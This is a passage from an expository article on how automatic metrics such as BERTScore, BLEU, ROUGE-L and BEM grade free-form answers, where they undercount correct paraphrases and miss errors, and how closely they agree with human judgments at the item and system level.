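3. It matches each word to the most similar word in the other answer.
4. It averages the cosines of these best matches. The average over the reference's words is recall R, and the average over the candidate's words is precision P.

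For a reference with m words and a candidate with n words, the formulas are:

R = (1/m) × sum, over the reference's words, of the highest cosine with any candidate word

P = (1/n) × sum, over the candidate's words, of the highest cosine with any reference word

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as before.

The matching is *greedy*, meaning that each word is matched to the most similar word in the other text regardless of the other matches. Several words can therefore share a match, which METEOR does not allow. Word order affects the score only by changing the contextual vectors.

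In this example, the reference is "She slept well" and the candidates are "She slept soundly" and "She slept badly." The cosines below are invented. To fit both candidates, the table uses the same vectors for "she" and "slept" in each, although they would differ slightly in practice.

| Reference word | she | slept | soundly | badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **she** | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **slept** | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
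| **well** | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

For "She slept soundly", the best matches are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93 in both directions, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.960. For "She slept badly", the last match is 0.92 instead of 0.93, so F1 is 0.957. ROUGE-L gives both candidates 0.67 because each shares two of its three words with the reference. Neither metric usefully separates the right answer from the wrong one, but BERTScore gives both a score close to 1.

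Precision and recall differ when the candidate adds words. If the first candidate were "She slept soundly until noon", and the best matches for "until" and "noon" scored 0.83 and 0.81, recall would stay at 0.96 but precision would fall to 0.90.

BERTScore can also weight words by inverse document frequency, as CIDEr does, so that rare words count more. If "she" occurs in half of the references and "slept" and "well" in one in a hundred each, the weights are 0.69, 4.61 and 4.61. Recall is then 0.952 for "soundly" and 0.947 for "badly", a slightly wider gap than without weighting. For a missing "not", weighting would narrow the gap, as with CIDEr, because "not" is common. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

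### Raw and rescaled scores

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but BERTScores fall in a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the learned vectors may be responsible. Greedy matching also pushes scores up, because it counts only the best match for each word. According to the software's release notes on PyUp, the range is "exceedingly small" with RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and good and bad examples get very similar scores.

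To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues measured a baseline b for each model and language. For each baseline, they made a million pairs of random sentences from a large collection of web text and averaged the scores. The rescaled score is:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

*PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the PyPI page for the official BERTScore software, gives an example in which the same English files score 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it. These figures imply that two unrelated English sentences typically score about 0.83 with RoBERTa-large, the model that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English. With this score as the baseline, the rescaled scores for "soundly" and "badly" are 0.76 and 0.75. Rescaling makes every gap about six times as wide but doesn't change the order of the answers or the correlation with human judgments.

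Scores from different models are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues' results with a multilingual version of BERT imply a baseline of about 0.61, so a raw score of 0.85 rescales to about 0.61 with that model and about 0.11 with RoBERTa-large. Rescaling only partly solves this, because it aligns the scores for random pairs and identical sentences, but two models can still spread the scores in between differently. The software prints a line recording the model, the layer that supplied the vectors, and the weighting and rescaling settings.

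Without those settings, published examples of the metric's failures are hard to interpret. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for a translated tweet in which "anger" had replaced "happiness", and attributes the score to opposites occurring in similar contexts. The explanation is sound, but if 0.85 is a raw RoBERTa-large score, it is barely higher than a random sentence would get.

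### Paraphrases that BERTScore recognises

BERTScore improves on word overlap mainly because it can reward a correct answer phrased in different words. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by their similarity to the references, with separate rankings for human scores, BERTScore and BLEU. In one sentence about Black Friday, the reference had "could be holding back spending" and the translation had "has put the brakes on spending". This pair ranked 73rd by human scores, 147th by BERTScore and 492nd by BLEU.

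BERTScore still misses some paraphrases. "All of this certainly exacts its toll", a translation whose reference was "All that stuff sure does take a toll", ranked 90th by human judgment and 454th by BERTScore. In another pair, the reference described a man as "about 5ft 11in tall" and the translation said "about 1,80 metres in size". That pair ranked 124th by human judgment and 551st by BERTScore. Recognising that the two heights are the same takes arithmetic, and BERTScore relies on similarity of context.

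The same ranking contains the opposite error. One translation had "a lack of knowledge of English" where the reference had German. People ranked it 558th out of 560, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. BLEU also ranked it too high, at 313th, but by less.

### Tests with small changes of meaning

Researchers have studied such errors systematically by making one change to a sentence and measuring how the score changes. The results depend heavily on what they compare the changed sentence with.

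*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tests metrics on 35 kinds of change to translations into English, with about 1,000 examples of most kinds. A metric passed if it scored the original translation above the changed copy. The most serious changes included adding a negation, replacing a word with its antonym, and changing a name or a number. On the most serious changes overall, BERTScore passed 98% of the time and BLEU 80%.

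That is a lenient test, since any drop in the score counts as a pass. Karpinska and colleagues also measured the size of the drop, as a fraction of the drop when they replaced the translation with a full stop. For BERTScore, the fraction was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for lowercasing the sentence. A grader who used BERTScore with a cutoff could therefore reject an answer for missing capitals and accept one with the wrong date.

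A correct answer in a grading task is often a paraphrase, so a harder and more relevant test compares a paraphrase with a near-copy that contains an error. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) built such a test for translations and summaries. For the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", the metric should score "Emerging markets will remain weak" higher than "Emerging economies won't remain weak". Other near-copies had a wrong number, name or pronoun. Chen and Eger report that none of BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE did better than chance.

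Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found the same pattern with real machine translation errors, such as missing words and wrong word order. For each German sentence they had a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of it and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the corrected version higher than the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. They then made the corrected version the reference, which the faulty translation resembled much more closely than the independent one did. BERTScore now scored the independent translation higher than the faulty one only 44% to 50% of the time for six of the seven error types, about the level of chance, and 73% of the time for the seventh, untranslated words. This was still a real improvement on BLEU, which did so less than 13% of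 the time for every error type.

Swapped roles are another hard case, because every word in "Flights from Florida to New York" also appears in "Flights from New York to Florida". Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs like this, only some of which were paraphrases. They measured how often a paraphrase pair scored higher than a non-paraphrase pair, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore reached 0.69, compared with 0.53 for BLEU and 0.54 for ROUGE-L. Contextual vectors evidently carry some information about words' roles, but BERTScore still gets about three comparisons in ten wrong.

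### Partial credit for wrong words

A missing "not" barely changes BERTScore because the score averages over all the words. In the headache question, the wrong answer "She would have gotten up with a headache" has a close match for every word in the reference except "not". If the other eight words matched at 0.98 and "not" matched at 0.88, recall would be 0.97. *SITAR* (2026), which proposes a metric for speech recognition, reports similar BERTScores of 0.987 and 0.967 for two examples about booking a flight in which "not" was deleted. In the lower-scoring example, the deletion reversed which flight the speaker wanted.

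Substituted words are a different matter, since here BERTScore can do worse than counting words. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small changes to clauses from Quebec statutes in French, each of which changed the clause's legal effect. Some replaced "must" with "may", and others multiplied an amount by ten or swapped the insurer with the insured. Baral scored each original clause against itself, the changed clause and an unrelated clause, then calculated how much of the distance from identical to unrelated the change covered:

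| Measure | Same clause | Changed clause | Unrelated clause | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, with the CamemBERTv2 model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Share of words in common | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The changes affected BERTScore less than they affected a plain count of shared words. Soft matching introduces this failure. BERTScore gives most of the credit for "may" in place of "must" because the words are related, while an overlap metric gives none. The effect should be greatest for one-word answers. If the reference is "1879" and the candidate is "1880", every overlap metric gives zero, but BERTScore gives whatever similarity the model assigns to the two years.

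The entailment measure in the table comes from a model trained for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Chen and Eger argue that this is the right basis for a metric, because two sentences are equivalent if each follows from the other, while similar sentences can contradict each other. Baral cautions that inference models train on many contrasts of this kind, so the model may have recognised the form of the changes. The test also had no harmless rewordings for comparison, so a measure that dropped sharply for every change would have done well on it.

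Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, changed the references instead of the candidates, in translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Typos in 30% of a reference lowered BERTScore by an average of 0.068, while reversing the meaning of its main verb lowered it by only 0.011. They also report that replacing names in the reference raised the score in 95% of cases. This result is hard to accept as it stands, because a metric based on shared characters rose by 43 points out of 100 on the same references. A different name can't add that much overlap with an unchanged translation, so the altered references probably differed in some other way.

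### Similarity between whole answers

Some grading software uses a simpler method related to BERTScore, in which a model turns each whole answer into a single vector and the program computes the cosine between the answer's vector and the reference's. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes an evaluator that accepts an answer if its cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested this cutoff with nine embedding set-ups, and it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. In a separate test of a program that checks whether rewritten instructions keep their meaning, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a cosine of 0.96.

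Frias shows that the apparent failure of embeddings to represent opposites is partly an effect of how people write test sentences. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a change of a word or two, while a paraphrase changes nearly all the words. When Frias compared reversals worded like the original with paraphrases worded very differently, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 tests. When the reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best models ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The test was small, with ten pairs of each kind per task. It suggests that the vectors contain information about reversed meaning, but that differences in wording usually outweigh it. This is a problem for grading, which requires telling correct answers in new words from wrong answers in the reference's words.

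## Why correct paraphrases score low, and the replies to that argument

The usual case against scoring free-form answers by their wording is a short argument:

1. A question has many correct wordings.
2. The reference answers are a sample of one or a few of them.
3. The metric gives credit for wording that the candidate shares with a reference.
4. So a correct answer in different words gets a low score.

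*Undercounting* means giving a low or failing score to an answer that people judge correct. All three premises hold for most free-form questions, but they hold more strongly for some questions and metrics than for others, so the amount of undercounting varies.

### How far the premises hold

The number of correct wordings depends on the question. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) calls the "huge space" of valid answers a major limitation of reference-based metrics. Questions with numeric answers have far fewer correct wordings. When Chen and colleagues built *MOCHA*, they excluded pairs from one dataset if the reference and the candidate were both numbers, because unequal numbers were always wrong. But the same quantity can be written in different ways. Bulian and colleagues cite a question about rising sea levels with the reference "50–140 cm",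 for which the candidate "0.5–1.4 m" has an F1 of zero.

Reference lists are short. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) used a Natural Questions test set, made up of search-engine queries, that averaged 1.74 references per question. Its test sets for SQuAD and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, had one reference per question. Extra references often add little variety. Annotators might highlight "Lenin" and "Chairman Lenin" in a passage, but nobody is expected to add "Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov". Still, when Bulian and colleagues scored the same SQuAD answers from three systems against all the references, an average of three per question, instead of just one, F1 rose by about 7.5 points for each system.

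The third premise is true of BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr by definition. It is less true of METEOR and BERTScore, which give credit for some words that differ from the reference answer, though METEOR's synonym matching doesn't help much in practice. For pairs of answers with no words in common, *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) found that METEOR and ROUGE-L had only a very weak correlation with human judgments, while F1 and BLEU were zero.

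A low score for a correct paraphrase does harm only when a wrong answer scores higher, as in the headache example, or when a program counts only answers above a cutoff as correct. For a rough sense of scale, Bulian and colleagues had people compare SQuAD answers with reference answers they did not exactly match, and the raters accepted 55% of the pairs as equivalent. Chen and colleagues looked at the 40 answers on which BLEU-1 differed most from a metric trained on human scores, and found that BLEU-1 had scored a correct paraphrase too low in 37 of them. Because these were the most extreme disagreements, the figure does not show how often BLEU-1 fails in general.

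### Four kinds of undercounted answer

The examples below come from *MOCHA*, *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019), and *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023).

| Kind | Question | Reference | Candidate | Automatic score | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | How would Jesse feel after Tracy helped out in an emergency? | grateful | thankful | BLEU-1: 0 | 5 out of 5 |
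| Identity known from the passage | Who comes to pick up the package? | drug dealers | two men | ROUGE-L: 0 | 5 out of 5 |
| Added detail | What feature do the doors have? | soundproofed | "They are heavily soundproofed to prevent the accused from hearing ..." | ROUGE-L: 0.15 | 5 out of 5 |
| Different content | What is an example of a government monopoly in the United States? | a list without the postal service | the United States Postal Service | exact match: 0 | correct |

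Low scores are easiest to fix when the paraphrase is a synonym. WordNet lists "thankful" and "grateful" together, so METEOR can match them. Its 2005 formula then gives a score of 0.5, the maximum for any one-word answer.

The answers "two men" and "drug dealers" refer to the same people only because the passage describes two men "who are drug dealers" arriving at the apartment. Overlap metrics and BERTScore compare the answers without the passage, so they cannot detect this equivalence.

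The answer about the doors contains the whole reference, so its recall is perfect. Its precision is 1/15, because only one of its 15 tokens appears in the reference. The other 14 tokens are accurate and come from the passage, but they lower its precision as much as 14 false ones would.

The postal service is a different case because it does not paraphrase any of the references. The candidate and the references say different things, as the two correct answers to the headache question do, so even a perfect matching program would reject the candidate. To avoid this kind of undercounting, the grader needs either a reference that says the same thing as the candidate or a way to judge from the passage and general knowledge, rather than by matching, whether the candidate is right.

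Kamalloo and colleagues show roughly how common each kind is. They ran 12 systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which systems get no passage. Two people judged all 1,490 distinct answers, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 493 answers that did not exactly match any reference. About half of these (50.3%) meant the same as a reference, and another 15.0% were more or less specific, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Questions with several possible answers accounted for 20.6%. Most of the rest, 14%, came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. One reference gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the correct answer was "Mestizos". Better matching would therefore still have missed up to a third of the undercounted answers. The share is probably higher for Cosmos QA, where many questions ask what *may* have happened.

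### Matching by equivalence

For answers that mean the same as a reference, Bulian and colleagues tried to replace word overlap with a direct test of equivalence. Under their definition, a candidate may add relevant information but may not lose any. F1 cannot capture this distinction because it is the same whichever answer is the reference. When asked why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, one system answered that the city lies on the border of several big floral regions. The reference was "location". Bulian and colleagues count the longer answer as an improvement, but its F1 is 0.14, and "location" would also score 0.14 if the longer answer were the reference.

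The raters saw the question, the passage, the reference answer and the candidate answer. They first decided whether the candidate was a completely different answer from the reference. If it wasn't, they decided whether it could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If it couldn't, they recorded which of these faults it had. The dataset contains 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples.

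Bulian and colleagues then trained BERT on 9,090 of the examples to predict the raters' verdicts. On test pairs that were not exact matches, the resulting model, BEM, agreed with the raters 89.7% of the time. Rejecting every pair would have been right 54.7% of the time. F1 reached 76.0% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 82.9% with the cutoff that worked best on the training data, while BERTScore reached at most 70.9%.

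BEM takes the question as input, but not the passage. Adding the passage during development lowered its accuracy from 90.7% to 89.5%, perhaps because only 2% to 3% of SQuAD pairs need a close look at the passage. Omitting the passage matters more for stories, where it may be needed to tell that "two men" are the drug dealers. BEM also tends to accept generated answers that add details, even though those details may be invented.

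Kamalloo and colleagues found that BEM accepted 276 of the 493 answers that exact match had wrongly rejected, including most of those that meant the same as a reference. But it rejected many answers to questions with several possible answers. These rejections made up 14% of the 493, compared with 20.6% for exact match.

### More references

Another reply is to collect more references, and for names a program can do so automatically. Si and colleagues looked up each reference in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias listed there. "Sun Life Stadium", for example, brought in "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium". For TriviaQA they used aliases from Wikipedia that come with the dataset. Natural Questions went from 1.74 references per question to 13.04. The exact-match score of the same system rose as follows:

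| Dataset | Original references | With aliases |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| SQuAD | 18.9 | 19.6 |

Accepting more answers as correct is bound to raise scores, and Si and colleagues point out that a list of every possible string would give every system a perfect score. They therefore checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset by hand, and 48, 50 and 47 were correct, in the order of the table. Aliases worked less well for finding extra training passages, where 16 of a sample of 50 for SQuAD were wrong. One question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, which is "the people's club", but the alias was the club's name, "Everton F.C."

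The aliases were accurate, but the gains were small outside TriviaQA, where 93% of answers are names of people, places or other entities. Only 32% of SQuAD's references had any aliases in the database. Cosmos QA's references are mostly clauses, such as "She would not have gotten up with a headache", and databases don't list aliases for clauses.

Reference answers can also be written as regular expressions, each of which can match many spellings. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 questions from a 2002 competition whose organisers had written such patterns. Human graders still gave systems scores that were on average 9.9 points higher than the scores from pattern matching.

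Of these remedies, only extra references can help when the candidate's content differs from the reference's, because a new reference can have new content. They work best when the correct answers are few enough to list in full, as with the members of a band.

### Metrics adapted to the type of question

In *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018) changed the metrics rather than the references for two common types of question. In answers to yes-no questions, one word can reverse the meaning, as in "has an impact on people" and "has no impact on people". In answers to entity questions, the names and numbers matter most. The two types made up 36.2% of DuReader, a Chinese dataset built from search queries.

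Their method adds a bonus to both the numerator and the denominator of each precision or recall fraction. For a yes-no question, every system labels its answer "yes", "no" or "depends", and the bonus is the overlap with references that have the same label. Suppose the question is whether skipping rope is an aerobic exercise. The candidate "Skipping rope is an aerobic exercise." has six two-word runs, counting the full stop as a word. Four of them occur in the references, including three in the reference also labelled "yes". With a bonus weight of 1, precision rises from 4/6, or 0.67, to (4 + 3)/(6 + 3), or 0.78. For entity questions, the bonus depends on how many words of the correct entities appear in the candidate.

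Yang and colleagues had two people score 2,500 answers by five systems from 1 to 5. They measured Pearson's r for individual answers, and also for systems' total scores on random sets of 30 questions:

| Metric | Individual answers, original | Individual answers, adapted | System scores, original | System scores, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.504 | 0.570 | 0.760 | 0.792 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.450 | 0.481 | 0.681 | 0.646 |

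The adaptation helped ROUGE-L in both comparisons, especially on entity questions, where the correlation for individual answers rose from 0.491 to 0.620. BLEU-4 became slightly worse at comparing systems. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because BLEU pools its counts over all the questions.

The bonus mainly separates right answers from wrong ones that look similar, and does little for paraphrases. The yes-no bonus counts shared words, so a correct "yes" answer that shares no words with the reference gets no bonus and scores zero. The bonus may also be too small to correct even the errors it is meant for. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the question is how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China. An answer that includes the correct "ten years" scores 0.45 on ROUGE-L, while a shorter one that omits it scores 0.53. The correct answer would score higher only with an entity weight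 above 2.6, but their experiments used 1.

Each new type of question would also need its own bonus. Chen and colleagues (2019) describe a dataset whose questions offer two options, such as "tip A" and "tip B". When the reference is "tip B", the wrong answer "tip A" has an F1 of 0.66, apparently because the standard program discards the "A" as an article.

### Shorter answers

Much undercounting comes from answer length, which seems easy to control by telling the model to be brief. If the model had answered just "soundproofed" to the question about the doors, it would have got full marks on ROUGE-L.

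Extra words lower a correct answer's ROUGE-L F1. If an answer of n words contains the whole of a one-word reference, its precision is 1/n and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three words and 0.4 for four. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* lists several papers that counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.5. At that cutoff, a correct answer of four or more words would fail against a one-word reference. The study itself prompted models for "a single brief but complete sentence", and few complete sentences have fewer than four words. It compared the scores with human verdicts on 450 answers and found that ROUGE-L's F1 depended heavily on length and favoured short answers. The best cutoff also varied from task to task.

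Length probably also explains some very low scores. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports BLEU-1 scores between 0.57% and 7.58% for four open models on 11,515 questions from Reddit. Two English texts of similar length have more than 0.57% of their words in common from "the", "to" and "and" alone, so the lowest score must largely reflect a mismatch in length.

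Showing a model examples of short answers does raise its exact-match score. Kamalloo and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with no examples and then with 64 questions and answers from the training data. Its exact-match score rose from 12.6% to 33.9%, but its score from human graders rose only from 71.4% to 75.8%, so most of the apparent improvement was in format. Even with examples, exact match missed more than half of the answers that people accepted.

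ROUGE-L recall does not penalize length, and in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* it agreed with human judgments better than ROUGE-L F1 did when only answers with perfect recall counted as correct. But it also gives a perfect score to a list of guesses that includes the right one. Neither shortening answers nor using recall helps with "thankful", "two men" or the postal service, which are already short.

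### Whether rankings survive

Perhaps a metric that undercounts correct answers is still good enough to rank systems on a leaderboard. If it misses a fifth of every system's correct answers, all the scores are too low, but the best system still comes first.

The reply works only if the metric treats the systems' correct answers alike. Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions with one-word references, and wrong answers score zero:

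| System | Correct answers | Wording of the correct answers | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | the reference's word | 0.60 |
| B | 80 | a seven-word sentence containing that word | 0.20 |
| C | 80 | the reference's word in half, a synonym in half | 0.40 |

System A ranks first although it is the least accurate. The average score is the share of correct answers multiplied by the average credit per correct answer. System A gets full credit for its 60 correct answers, so a system with 80 correct answers needs an average credit above 0.75 to beat it. System B's average credit is 0.25 because its answers are wordy, and system C's is 0.5 because it paraphrases.

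Rankings tend to hold up when systems answer in the same style. The three systems that Bulian and colleagues compared on SQuAD all copy spans from the passage, and exact match, F1, BEM and human raters put them in the same order. Exact match gave them 71.6%, 88.6% and 89.8%, and people gave them 83.3%, 96.7% and 96.8%. (The top two were too close for the human ratings to separate them.)

The human grading by Kamalloo and colleagues shows what happened when a language model entered a competition among systems with a different style. Ten of the 12 systems were trained to give short answers from retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the other two were the versions of InstructGPT. This is a selection:

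| System | Exact match | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT with examples ranked second to last by exact match but first by human grading. Over all 12 systems, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was only 0.23. Without the two InstructGPT entries, τ is about 0.65, since the rankings agree on the order of 36 of the remaining 45 pairs and disagree on only 7. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the two InstructGPT systems, which worded their answers differently.

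The 2002 competition questions produced a similar reversal. A statistical system that had competed in 2002 scored higher than every modern system in the test when graded by the answer patterns, but human graders ranked both versions of InstructGPT above it.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* makes the same point mathematically about a different kind of ranking, that of methods for estimating the uncertainty of a model's answers. Each method is scored by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random correct answer lower uncertainty than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. To calculate AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are correct, and they often use a metric such as ROUGE-L to decide.

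Suppose the metric is right about a share *a* of the answers it labels correct and a share *b* of those it labels incorrect. If its errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, the study's formula simplifies to:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, true values of 0.8 and 0.7 shrink to 0.68 and 0.62. The gap narrows but the order stays the same, as it does whenever a + b is more than 1. This is the exact form of the shared-bias reply, which assumes that the errors are unrelated to what is being compared.

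In practice, ROUGE-L's errors are related to uncertainty scores, because ROUGE-L marks correct long answers as wrong and several uncertainty methods give longer answers higher uncertainty. When overlap metrics or BERTScore supplied the correctness labels, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score worked about as well as the actual uncertainty methods. When a language model graded the answers instead, length did worse than all of those methods.

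### BLEU as a training reward

The best recent evidence in BLEU's favour comes from training language models. Developers often improve a model by rewarding it for good responses, usually with a second model, the *reward model*, predicting which responses people would prefer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward model with BLEU.

The first test measured how well BLEU predicts human preferences, using 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' responses. The dataset has no reference answers, so other language models wrote them. With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the response that people preferred 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer response matched their preference 65.1% of the time. A large reward model scored 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures).

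They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 5,000 prompts. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward, to 45.9 with a reward model, and to 40.0 when it was trained to imitate the references. Two annotators then blindly compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions. One rated the BLEU-trained version at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained version in 47.5% of cases.

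These results don't conflict with the argument about paraphrases. Chang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts didn't matter, and the responses were long. A ten-word answer has 34 runs of one to four words and a 300-word response has 1,194, so a few word choices that don't match the references affect the longer response's score much less. Scoring correct paraphrases too low also does less harm in training than in grading, because the model can learn to use the references' wording with little loss of quality.

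Even so, BLEU's success depended on good references of a suitable length. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model, BLEU agreed with people over 72% of the time. With one from a very small model, it agreed 60.9% of the time, which was worse than picking the longer response. Agreement was only 69.5% with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, probably because those references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where, as Chang and colleagues note, equivalent expressions can look quite different.

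## How closely the metrics follow human judgments

Researchers test a metric by running it on answers that people have already scored and measuring how well the two sets of scores agree. They can measure agreement on individual answers (*item-level agreement*) or on which system is better overall (*system-level agreement*), and a metric can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Item-level and system-level agreement

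Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions, and two metrics mark each answer right or wrong. Metric 1 marks a quarter of the answers incorrectly, at the same rate for every system and for good and bad answers. Metric 2 errs only by marking half of system A's correct answers wrong because they are wordy.

| | People accept | Metric 1 accepts | Metric 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 65 | 40 |
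| System B | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| System C | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Same verdict as people | | 75% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa with people | | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Pearson's r over the three systems | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Metric 2 grades individual answers more accurately than metric 1, but it gives the best system the same score as the worst. Metric 1's mistakes narrow the gaps between the three systems' scores without changing their order. If those mistakes were random, each system's score would typically be off by about four points with 100 questions and by less than one point with 2,500. Adding questions would not help metric 2, because all its mistakes are on one system.

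Real metrics often behave like metric 1. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*, reports that for translation into English, BLEU correlated with human scores at above 0.9 when comparing systems but below 0.5 when comparing sentences. Wei suggests that a metric may be reliable at only one end of the quality scale. When Wei sorted Chinese-to-English translations into thirds by human score, BLEU barely separated the bad third from the middle third, but a very high BLEU score nearly always meant a good translation. A system that produces more good translations therefore gets a higher average, even though BLEU cannot rank most of its sentences correctly. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such tests, describes this gap between system-level and sentence-level correlation as a pattern across studies.

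In question answering, a metric can also score individual answers differently from people and still rank systems much as they do. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine language models answer 400 TriviaQA questions and compared several automatic graders with people. One grader, "contains", accepts an answer if a reference appears anywhere inside it. Its agreement with people, measured by Scott's pi, was only 0.64, compared with 0.96 between individual human judges and their majority vote. Yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Thakur and colleagues compare such a grader to a very strict teacher who gives everyone low marks but still ranks the students correctly.

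Ignoring extra words helped "contains" here, because it treats a wordy model and a terse one alike. Exact match does not, and its agreement with people varied more from model to model than that of any other grader. The wide range of the nine models, from a small Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, also helped, because large differences in ability are easy to detect. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied the harder case of two systems with nearly the same automatic score. For such pairs of summarisation systems, its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was near zero. Researchers who use ROUGE to decide whether a small change improved their system are usually comparing pairs like these.

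Not every metric correlates well with ratings, even when scores are averaged over each model's outputs. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares metrics with ratings by a person and a language model on the outputs of nine models. ROUGE-L's correlation with one rater was 0.51 over single outputs and 0.90 over the models' averages. With the other rater, it was 0.31 and 0.73. BLEU-1's correlations over the averages were only 0.43 and 0.17, and with nine models neither value is distinguishable from zero.

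### Ways to compute a correlation

When several systems answer many questions, there is more than one way to compute the correlation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, describe four. Let x(i, j) be the metric's score for system i's answer to question j, and z(i, j) the human score for the same answer:

| Grouping | Calculation |
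|---|---|
| Global | correlate x(i, j) with z(i, j) over all answers at once |
| By question | correlate over the systems for each question, then average over the questions |
| By system | correlate over the questions for each system, then average over the systems |
| System level | average each system's scores first, then correlate the averages |

The first three measure item-level agreement. The global figure also reflects differences between groups of answers. If one system is terrible and another is excellent, a metric that can only distinguish the two systems will have a high global correlation, even though it can't grade the answers within either system. Grouping by system removes that effect.

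Each grouping can use Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ, which makes twelve measures. Gao and colleagues applied them to 32 metrics on a set of news summaries. No two measures ranked the metrics identically, and changing the grouping altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient did. The global Pearson correlation was best at telling metrics apart and gave the most stable ranking when they split the data in half. System-level correlations were the weakest on both counts, which is unsurprising because they have only one data point per system. Wei recommends using systems of different types and at least five of them, the fewest with which a correlation can reach statistical significance.

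### Three datasets in 2019

In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues tested the usual metrics on three kinds of reading-comprehension answer. They used 500 answers to questions from NarrativeQA, 300 from SemEval-2018 Task 11 and 500 from ROPES. The SemEval questions are about everyday activities, such as changing the batteries in an alarm clock. They are multiple-choice, so the researchers used the correct option as the reference and had a model write its own answer. ROPES is a span-selection dataset about causes and effects, and its official metric is F1. Only one model answered the questions in each dataset, so the study measures only item-level agreement.

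Chen and colleagues removed every answer that exactly matched a reference, because they wanted to know how the metrics do when string matching is no help. Two of them then rated each remaining answer from 1 to 5 by how closely it captured the same information as the reference. The two raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on NarrativeQA, 0.85 on SemEval and 0.96 on ROPES. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each metric and the average of their normalised ratings:

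| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
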